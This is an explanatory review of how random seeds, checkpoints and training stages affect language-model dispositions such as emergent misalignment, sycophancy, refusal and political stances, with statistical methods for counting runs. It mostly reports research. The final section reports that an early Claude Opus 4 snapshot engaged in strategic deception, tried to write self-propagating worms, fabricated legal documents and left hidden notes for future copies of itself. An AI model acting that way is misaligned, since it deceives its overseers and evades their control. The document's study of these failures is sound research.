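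### What a base model makes possible

A more promising explanation is that the studies used different kinds of test questions. Zhong and colleagues tested their models mainly on questions like the training examples, where fine-tuning can teach most of what a model needs. Chang and colleagues tested refusal on unfamiliar prompts, after removing those that overlapped with the training data. When post-training doesn't determine how a model should respond to a prompt, the response may depend more on what the model learned in pretraining.

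Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found this pattern in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They pretrained 278 small language models, which differed only in their seed, on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. They did not give the models the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate an angle from four cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The difficult test mixed cities from both regions.

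Most models learned the familiar version well, with a median accuracy of 89 percent. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, although the models' final pretraining errors were all within 5 percent of each other. To find out which stage mattered, Yang and Park fine-tuned each of seven base models with 14 different data orders. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 percent of the variance in accuracy on the mixed questions.

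That figure depends on the choice of base models. The seven came from all levels of performance, which exaggerates the differences between them. When Yang and Park repeated the experiment with 43 randomly chosen base models and ten data orders each, the share fell to 73.6 percent. The random sample is the better guide to what another pretraining run would do, but both shares are large.

The influence of the fine-tuning seed also depended on the base model. Across the 14 data orders, accuracy on the mixed questions varied by only 3 to 5 points for the two worst of the seven base models, but by 17 to 21 points for three borderline ones. Averaging the effect of the fine-tuning seed into a single percentage can hide this difference, so it makes sense to look at the spread within each base model first.

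Yang and Park also tested whether the base model caused the difference by training two poor base models to match the internal activity of a good one. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28 and 27 percent. When the poor models were instead trained to match the good one's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 7 percent. Good and poor base models could make nearly the same predictions about ordinary text and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning. A similar transfer worked between PolyPythias models, raising accuracy on a two-step reasoning test from 22 to 40 percent at the 160-million-weight size.

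Most of this evidence comes from tiny models in an invented world, and it concerns an ability, not a disposition such as refusal. The pretraining run also doesn't always matter more on unfamiliar questions. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT base model 100 times, and the resulting models still differed widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. That base model might have been a borderline case, like the three base models whose results varied most, but a study with only one base model can't show this. Some narrow fine-tuning recipes also make certain runs broadly misaligned and leave others unaffected. Even branches of one pretraining run that differ only in their final data can refuse differently after the same post-training.

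The two results therefore probably describe different situations. In the BERT study, fine-tuning taught a new task through a new layer, and the test questions resembled the training examples. In the refusal study, post-training shaped models that already wrote text, and the researchers tested them on prompts that the training covered poorly. But the studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

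A team could test this more directly by adding a small classifier to each of DataDecide's base models. They could then fine-tune each model on the sentence task several times, changing the classifier's starting weights in some runs and the order of the examples in others. If fine-tuning seeds contributed most of the variance here too, the task would be the likely reason for the conflict. If pretraining runs contributed most of it, the more likely reason would be the difference between BERT and models that generate text.

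## Fine-tuning runs that split into two kinds

Sometimes a trait appears in some repeated runs and not in others, with few or no runs in between. A standard deviation describes these runs less well than runs whose scores scatter around an average.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant ten times with one recipe and measures what percentage of each model's answers to harmless questions are harmful. The sorted results are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 38, 42 and 45. The mean is 13 and the standard deviation is 20, so a paper might report "13 ± 20 percent". But someone who uses this recipe is unlikely to get a model that gives harmful answers 13 percent of the time. They will probably get one that rarely gives harmful answers, about seven times in ten, or one that gives them to about 40 percent of questions, about three times in ten. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is −7 to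 33 percent, which includes impossible negative values and excludes all three bad runs.

Three numbers describe these runs better: the share p of runs with the trait, the average score m₁ of those runs, and the average score m₀ of the rest. Together they produce the mean:

mean = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

The mean here is 0.3 × 41.7 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 13. The gap between the two groups accounts for 99 percent of the variance, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much runs of the same kind differ. The mean is also ambiguous, because a remedy could lower it to 9 either by reducing the bad runs from three in ten to two or by making them a third less harmful. A developer who tests every model and retrains the bad ones would benefit mainly from having fewer bad runs.

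Averages over a few runs can hide a split. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) follows the common practice of repeating each experiment with three seeds and reporting the mean. With the invented recipe, three runs would include exactly one bad model 44 percent of the time, and their mean would be about 14. Three mildly harmful models could have the same mean. Reporting all three scores would distinguish the two cases.

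Many recipes don't produce two kinds of run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuned models for each pairing of base model and dataset, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. In the most extreme example, a small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though some of that gap came from randomly sampled answers. An average summarizes these runs fairly because they all went the same way.

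### Sudden abilities as changing odds

The most thorough evidence of split outcomes comes from a dispute over why some abilities seem to be missing from small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Some researchers think a model must reach a certain size to learn these abilities. Others think the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose instead that each run either learns the ability or doesn't, and that the odds of learning it change gradually with size. Researchers usually train one model per size, so their curve jumps when one model happens not to learn the ability and the next one does.

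Zhao and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then giving them 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each model size. At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the 40-digit sums. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing group. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, but the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those runs also mostly rose gradually. Successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

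In a second task, counting from one number to another, mean accuracy over 250 seeds per size fell and then recovered as the models got wider. The dip came from a drop in the share of successful runs, while accuracy among those runs improved steadily with width. The mean alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that some larger models were worse at counting.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the scoring had created the two groups, since a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. They used a continuous measure, each model's largest prediction error on any digit of the answer, and the runs still formed clusters.

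Researchers replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, with random weights. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, using 80 sets of random weights for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most models with half a billion weights scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent, one group stayed near zero and another scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 models scored about 25 percent or higher. Models three times as large did so reliably with the 10 percent mixture.

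To check that the plotting hadn't produced the two groups, Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The split at 10 percent was significant (p < 0.001), even when they measured prediction error instead of accuracy. Prediction error on the training text had only one peak, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the split. These results support the idea less directly than the addition results do, because all 80 runs shared most of their pretrained weights, and much of the split came from whether a model had learned the answer format.

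Zhao and colleagues' last experiment is the most relevant to dispositions, because the runs differed in which rule they learned. They trained small models to turn statements into questions on examples that fit two rules. The first rule, which is the correct one, moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the second moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the second gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training data also included statements to copy, whose structure could favor either rule. When 90 percent of these favored the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70 percent on sentences that separate the rules, so they applied neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0.

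The larger models were each more consistent, but they didn't all agree with one another. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when every copied statement favored the right one. A disposition could split across runs in the same way if the training data fit two policies equally well, which is a form of underspecification.

### The same pattern in full pretraining runs

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar splits in the PolyPythias models, which have ten complete pretraining runs per size. In one task, a model has to continue a repeated sequence of digits by copying what came after the same digit earlier. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned this, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

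The ability appeared abruptly in each run, but at different times. Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the change. Copying the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one, in up to 16 places, recovered most of the improvement. The models therefore seem to have been held back because they had not yet learned where to look in the text. Because the timing varies, a split can also be temporary. Two runs that would both learn an ability may look like different kinds of model if training stops when only one has learned it.

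Knowing a run's seed doesn't help predict its group unless someone has already run that seed. In their artificial world of cities, Yang and Park combined the starting weights from one pretraining seed with the data order from another. Good results depended on the combination, and a seed's original score on unfamiliar questions didn't predict how well its starting weights or its data order did in other combinations.

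### Emergent misalignment

A split between runs would probably matter most for *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in many other settings. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each dataset. Wrong answers in every field caused misalignment on a set of 44 test questions, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became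 misaligned. In these results, the effect seems to follow reliably from the data.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, got a much less uniform result. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, separately on insecure code and on secure code. Each version then completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The difference in scores between the secure and insecure versions measures emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained with two seeds, but one model has results for only the first.

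| Model | Weights | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| seven other models | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 (six models) |

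An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap in the direction of misalignment. Only two of the 12 models had such a gap with both seeds, and three more had one with a single seed.

In those three models, misalignment looks more like a trait that varies in strength from run to run than one that appears in one run and not in the other. All three had a positive gap with both seeds. With its first seed, Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the significance cutoff (p = 0.051), and its gap was about the same size as the significant one for Qwen3-235B. The test also treats only the answers as samples, so it can't show whether two runs of a recipe differ more than usual. Two runs would be too few to establish a split into two kinds anyway.

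The choice of data has a clearer effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. This looks like the MMLU experiment, in which the seed decided the outcome at an intermediate share of exam questions but hardly mattered once the share was high enough. Wang and colleagues also found less misalignment from code than from bad advice, so the effect of insecure code may be weak enough for chance to matter.

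The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study measured 20 percent misaligned answers on eight questions that its team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Anyone counting runs with the trait therefore needs to fix the questions and the cutoff before looking at the runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen datasets, reports that two models with the same rate of misalignment may misbehave in entirely different ways, so runs counted as having the trait may still differ.

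### Size, early stopping and base models

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.90 for medical advice. But the result for code depends on a few models with more than 200 billion weights, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. They acknowledge that the two largest effects, or differences between model families, could explain it.

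Early stopping often prevented the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps of a run of about 40 steps and looked for the last one without a significant gap. In the seven runs on insecure code that became misaligned, the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average by this checkpoint. But the right place to stop depended on the seed, so a developer can't choose a stopping step from one run and rely on it in the next. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, and at step 12 the model had learned only 75 percent of the task. The checkpoints labeled safe may also have had gaps too small for the test to detect.

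Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a second kind of outcome in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well but stayed better aligned. The differences they found were probably noise, since they shrank with more sampled answers. This suggests that the runs didn't split into two kinds on this dataset, at least when the schedule varied. Zhang and colleagues also used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores between questions. So the questions a misaligned model answers badly depend partly on the model it started from.

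The starting model can even reverse the effect of fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned a series of pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction flipped repeatedly as pretraining went on. The share of bad runs estimated from one base model therefore applies only to that model.

### Two meanings of "brittle"

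In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment brittle, by which they mean sensitive to the data. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Initially, about 40 safe examples realigned the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model. This result shows that a small change to a training recipe, here the length of the answers, can matter, but it doesn't show whether repeated runs of one recipe would agree.

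Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested brittleness across seeds. They fine-tuned models on examples of a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained each new model on the previous model's answers to see whether the trait would grow. It usually stayed the same or faded, but it grew in a few settings. In one of these, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and faded when it had learned from 26.

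Roe and colleagues reran four of the cases in which a trait had grown, ten times each with new seeds. When they kept the original first model, sycophancy grew again in five of the ten reruns and optimism in none. When they also retrained the first model, none of the traits grew again. Sycophancy therefore split across runs, at least for one particular first model. The growth in the original cases was probably due to chance, because the team had found them by searching many settings for growth. The most striking results of such a search tend to repeat less often than the first result suggests.

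### How many runs it takes to see an outcome

If a recipe produces a trait in a share p of its runs, each run has a chance of 1 − p of lacking it. The chance that k independent runs all lack it is:

chance of missing the trait = (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of runs with the trait | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 25 runs | Runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5 |
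| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 28% | 59 |

If one run in five has a trait, a sample of three runs would miss it about half the time, and a sample of ten would miss it 11 percent of the time.

A researcher who has seen no cases can turn the formula around and ask how common the trait could still be. The 95 percent upper limit is the share at which n runs would all lack the trait just 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

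upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an outcome occurs in none of the runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is 63 percent after three runs, 26 percent after ten and 11 percent after 25. Optimism grew in none of the ten reruns that kept the first model, so it could still grow in up to about a quarter of such reruns. Schreiber and Goldstein trained six models with both seeds without seeing misalignment, and the limit for each is 78 percent. If all six had the same odds, their 12 runs together would lower the limit to 22 percent, but the models differ so much in size that their odds may well differ too.

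When all n runs have the trait, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/n) on the true share. If all three GPT-4o runs on one of Wang and colleagues' datasets were misaligned, the true share could be as low as 37 percent. When only some runs have the trait, a standard interval for a proportion applies. If five of ten reruns are sycophantic, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

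These limits depend only on whether each run has the trait, and they assume independent runs, so limits calculated from fine-tuning runs of one base model apply only to that model. For rare and serious outcomes, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in a hundred turns out misaligned, a developer would need 299 runs with no misaligned results. Testing the model she plans to release would usually take fewer resources.

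## Following a disposition through the checkpoints of a run

When one run of a recipe has a trait and another lacks it, the second run may only be slower to develop it. By measuring the trait at many checkpoints of both runs, a researcher can find out whether this is the case, which stage of training introduced the trait, and whether it was still changing when training ended. Careless measurement can make a steady disposition look as if it changed during training.

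### Spacing the checkpoints

Many changes in pretraining happen very early. In PolyPythias, the sudden shift toward male words came between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000. If a researcher tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the first would be at step 14,300. All ten would show the shift, so she couldn't tell when it happened.

It makes sense to test at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about a thousand, and at equal intervals after that. The PolyPythias checkpoints are spaced this way. In those runs, doubling to the end would leave a gap between steps 65,536 and 131,072, which is nearly half of training, and a late change could happen anywhere inside it.

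Behavior changes quickly again early in each post-training stage, so each stage needs its own closely spaced checkpoints, plus one from just before it begins. If two consecutive tested checkpoints have very different scores, the researcher can also test any the developer saved between them. She should decide beforehand when the trait counts as having appeared, for example at the first checkpoint that reaches half the final score, because a cutoff chosen afterward can make a gradual rise look sudden.

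### Using one test throughout

Every checkpoint should get the same items, prompts, sampling settings and scoring method. Otherwise a change in the score could come from a change in the test. This is hardest when a base model becomes an assistant, because the two need different prompts.

Researchers have found several question formats that a base model can answer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights to test whether text about AI systems in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with two actions, and the model only has to pick one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the AI's own. They asked about each scenario in eight versions, using four wordings and both orders of the answers, because small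 models often favor whichever option comes first.

Another method is to let the model write freely. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, added the word "Response:" after each question so that a base model would answer the question instead of continuing it. Free answers are closer to what users see, but they need a classifier, which may handle the rambling text of an early checkpoint badly.

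If the assistant needs a different format from the base model, the researcher can also test the assistant in the base model's format. If the assistant scores similarly in both formats, the format change probably didn't cause the difference between the base model and the assistant.

The sycophancy researcher must also decide which questions to use at each checkpoint, because she tests only those the model answers correctly. An early checkpoint might answer 200 of her thousand questions correctly and a later one 900. If she selects the questions again for each checkpoint, the later sets will include harder ones, on which the model may abandon its correct answers more easily. Sycophancy could then appear to rise just because the model learned more. She could use only the questions that all the checkpoints answer correctly, though these will be mostly easy ones.

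### Disposition or competence

A model that can't follow a question has no measurable disposition on it, but it still gets a score. Suppose a test offers a good and a bad action, and a model that doesn't understand the scenario picks one at random. If g is the share of answers that are guesses and r is how often the model picks the bad action when it does understand, then:

measured rate = (1 − g) × r + g × 0.5

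Suppose r is 10 percent throughout training. At an early checkpoint, where 80 percent of the answers are guesses, the measured rate is 42 percent. At a later checkpoint, where 10 percent are guesses, it is 14 percent. The rate would have dropped only because the model learned to read the questions, though the model would seem to have become much safer.

The researcher can correct for this with a control question about the same scenarios that has a right answer, such as which of the two actions the developers requested. With two options, accuracy is 1 − g/2, so 60 percent accuracy means 80 percent of the answers were guesses. She can then solve the first formula for r. This assumes that the control question is about as hard as the real one. When nearly every answer is a guess, the estimate becomes useless, and she should report that the model can't yet be tested this way.

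Tice and colleagues' ordinary base model picked the misaligned action 45 percent of the time on questions drawn from articles about AI safety, which is close to guessing and so hard to interpret. A model of the same size did so only 9 percent of the time after training on extra text about well-behaved AI systems, so models of this size can probably tell the two actions apart. The team also added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in training to familiarize the models with the format. Checkpoints from before and after this addition would differ in their ability to take the test as well as in their dispositions.

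### Thirty checkpoints are not thirty models

Each checkpoint is the previous one plus the weight updates made since then. Neighboring checkpoints share the same starting weights and almost all of their training, so a run that happens to become sycophantic will probably be sycophantic at all of its late checkpoints.

Suppose runs of a recipe differ in their sycophancy scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each run's score varies by 2 points from one checkpoint to the next. A researcher with one run averages the scores of its last 30 checkpoints. If she treats them as 30 independent models, she will calculate a standard error of 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. But as an estimate for the recipe, the average has a standard error of √(5² + 2²/30), or 5.0 points, compared with 5.4 for a single checkpoint. Averaging removes most of the variation between checkpoints but doesn't reduce the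 difference between runs. In practice it removes less of this variation than the calculation assumes, because the scores of neighboring checkpoints tend to move together. The spread among the last checkpoints can still give a rough idea of how noisy a test is.

Treating checkpoints as independent can also lead to false explanations. Many scores rise during training, so any two of them will usually correlate across the checkpoints of one run. Sycophancy and exam scores rising together in one run is therefore weak evidence that either causes the other. Stronger evidence would be sycophancy appearing earlier, across several runs, in those whose exam scores rose earlier.

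The checkpoints of a single run can show when a disposition changed in that run. A researcher who asks two checkpoints the same questions and compares the answers pair by pair can detect quite small changes, and these will be real changes in that model.

### When persona vectors appear

Researchers can also trace a trait inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A *persona vector* is the direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, calculated as the average activation while the model writes text that shows the trait, minus the average while it writes text that shows the opposite. Adding the vector to the activations as the model writes, called *steering*, should strengthen the trait.

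Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four such vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, taking more checkpoints from early in training than from later. Base models don't follow instructions to play a role, so the team wrote descriptions of a character called Alex, malicious in one version and kind in the other, and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Another language model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept only those that passed on both.

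To test a vector, they added it to the model's activations while the model continued 20 neutral prompts, then measured how much the trait score rose. They scaled the vector to the typical size of the activations because that size changes a lot during pretraining, which would otherwise make checkpoints hard to compare.

The first working vectors appeared after only 0.22 percent of training. Before that, the model's text was incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the method may have missed vectors that formed earlier. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one had barely any effect even at the end of pretraining. The team suggests this is because malice is common and simple in online text, whereas humor takes a better grasp of language.

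The team then used vectors from each base checkpoint to steer the finished assistant, Olmo 3 Instruct. Even the early vectors worked, and later ones generally worked better. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

The team also steered the model after each post-training stage. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector. Preference optimization weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and reinforcement learning made little further difference.

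A steering effect shows that a model can express a trait when pushed, but not that it is disposed to. Without steering, the final base model's continuations scored about 1.5 out of 100 for evil, and steering raised the score by about 11 points. The prompts were also about a character, Alex, and a model that has learned to write a flattering character won't necessarily give in to a user who objects. Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely do.

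The evil vector also depends on how researchers extract it. Using dialogues or stories instead of descriptions produced vectors whose cosine similarity to one another was below 0.5, though all of them made the model more malicious.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights. Its vectors were already present at the first available checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through training. But evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so a vector that forms early may not survive post-training. Each model comes from a single training run, and nobody has shown that another run of the Olmo 3 recipe would develop these traits in the same order.

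### How post-training changes a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues tracked language models' opinions through post-training. They chose 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They averaged these probabilities for each topic to get the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent of them.

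They fine-tuned four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, each with 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model separately on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model. For each stance, they measured how far its probability moved and what fraction of the training steps it took to get close to its highest or lowest point.

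Fine-tuning on WildChat made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, and most of this change took only 9 percent of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. These shifts came from the training data, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Part of the early change may be a gain in competence, because a base model that gives off-topic answers would probably count as neutral. But a gain in competence can't explain why the same base model moved in different directions on the two datasets.

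The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models further with three preference optimization methods. PPO trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the language model for answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. DPO skips the separate model and directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting model. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and only requires the preferred answer to be more probable by a fixed margin.

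| Method | Change in support for immigration, ordinary preference data | Change when every preferred answer supports the topic |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 points | 0 points |
| DPO | +2 points | +53 points |
| SimPO | +18 points | +15 points |

The ordinary data came from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ranked answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization on such data hardly changes a model's values. That is a little strong, because on climate change PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO by 27. But the changes were usually smaller than those from fine-tuning. The team's explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style and length, so training on them does little to change the model's opinions.

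To test this explanation, they had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer either the supportive answers or the opposing ones. PPO still changed almost nothing, probably because of its penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed more change. DPO strongly amplified support when supportive answers were preferred. It moved the model only partway when opposing answers were preferred, because the model initially gave those answers a low probability. SimPO made modest changes at every margin they tried. The contrast between the paired answers seems to explain DPO's result well, but not SimPO's, because SimPO moved the model about as far on ordinary data.

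These results are compatible with those from Olmo 3, where preference optimization weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors. Preference data that reward harmless answers over harmful ones provide a contrast that UltraFeedback lacks on political topics. So the stage that changes a disposition depends on which stage has data about it. A finding like "fine-tuning sets a model's values" may not apply to a recipe with different preference data.

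### Questionnaires before and after alignment training

A study can also compare just two checkpoints, the base model and the finished assistant. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested six base models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and the instruction-tuned version of each. They gave every model one questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits and another on self-regulation. They collected 27 answers to each question, using three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three temperature settings and three repetitions.

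The instruction-tuned models rated themselves about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, about 0.5 higher on agreeableness, and about 1 lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. The tuned models' answers also varied less on five of the six traits, and the relationships between their traits were more like those in people. For example, models that scored higher on neuroticism scored lower on self-regulation.

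The researchers then tested whether self-descriptions predicted behavior in 12 instruction-tuned models, using tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction expected from research on people, which is about what chance would produce. Prompting a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as far more agreeable but hardly affected whether it gave up its answers to moral dilemmas.

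The comparison before and after training therefore shows a change in how models fill in questionnaires. Han and colleagues didn't give the behavioral tasks to the base models, so their study can't show whether alignment training changed behavior too. The base models' answers could also vary because a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may choose numbers on a scale almost at random. A change in the habit of favoring one end of the scale, which Meyer and colleagues found, could also look like a shift in several traits at once.

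### What the model trained on last

Two checkpoints can have the same disposition and still react differently to further training. The models of Tice and colleagues may be an example. Their base model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI systems picked the misaligned action 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary base model. After identical post-training, the ordinary model was the more misaligned of the two.

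The team trained only one model per condition, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, and their error bars cover only the wording of the prompts. They cite PolyPythias among their evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, but in that study accuracy was stable while bias scores varied a lot. A gap of six points could easily be chance, but that is a much less plausible explanation for the drop from 45 to 9 percent in the model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems. After post-training, this model was still at 9 percent, compared with 34 for the ordinary one, when both had a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior.

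*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports an experiment to test the effect of the last pretraining data. Starting from an early checkpoint of the billion-weight OLMo 2 model, at 49 billion tokens, the researchers continued training six copies on 500 million tokens each. The copies trained respectively on ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, and safety text. The safety text described harmful requests and unsafe draft answers, and then criticized them. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples, and the same preference optimization with DPO on UltraFeedback.

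After fine-tuning, the copies were nearly identical, and the safety copy refused harmful requests no more often than the web copy. DPO then made all of them refuse less, because its data reward helpfulness. Lu and colleagues call this loss *erosion*:

erosion = refusal rate after fine-tuning − refusal rate after DPO

The next table shows the erosion, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests. The last two columns come from another experiment, in which some copies trained on filtered web text and then safety text, and others trained in the reverse order.

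| Test set | Web text only | Safety text only | Both, safety last | Both, safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The safety copy kept more of its refusals on every test, but the advantage disappeared when web text came after the safety text. The other kinds of text gave little or no protection, except that the educational text helped on some tests. The writing about how AI should behave contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but didn't have the same effect, so copying stock phrases probably doesn't explain the safety copy's advantage.

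Another experiment used reinforcement learning instead of DPO to train both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each learned to solve about 59 percent of the problems. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy, although the task had nothing to do with safety.

The effect shrank when training started from later checkpoints. The 500 million tokens were about 1 percent of the copies' earlier training, and the average protection was 9.1 points. Starting from a checkpoint at 504 billion tokens, it fell to 3.0 points, with a standard deviation across seeds of 4.5. From a checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5. A few hundred million tokens at the end of a full pretraining run would therefore hardly matter, but real recipes often have much longer final stages. In Tice and colleagues' recipe, the last stage before post-training was 9 percent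 of all the base model's training tokens.

The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, and a classifier that judged the harmfulness of the answers found at most a weak difference between the two copies. The three seeds in the main experiment varied only the later stages, so each copy comes from a single run of its last 500 million tokens. Chance differences between those two runs could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The same contrast appeared in a Pythia model, although there the copies didn't start with equal refusal rates.

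The copies would have looked interchangeable on a refusal test given after fine-tuning. But a developer who trained one of them further, even on arithmetic, would have ended up with a noticeably more or less cautious assistant depending on the copy.

### Early snapshots of a released model

Outside testers often receive a model before its training is finished, and their findings may not apply to the version people use. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot. Fortune (2025) reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Apollo saw it try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies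 of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

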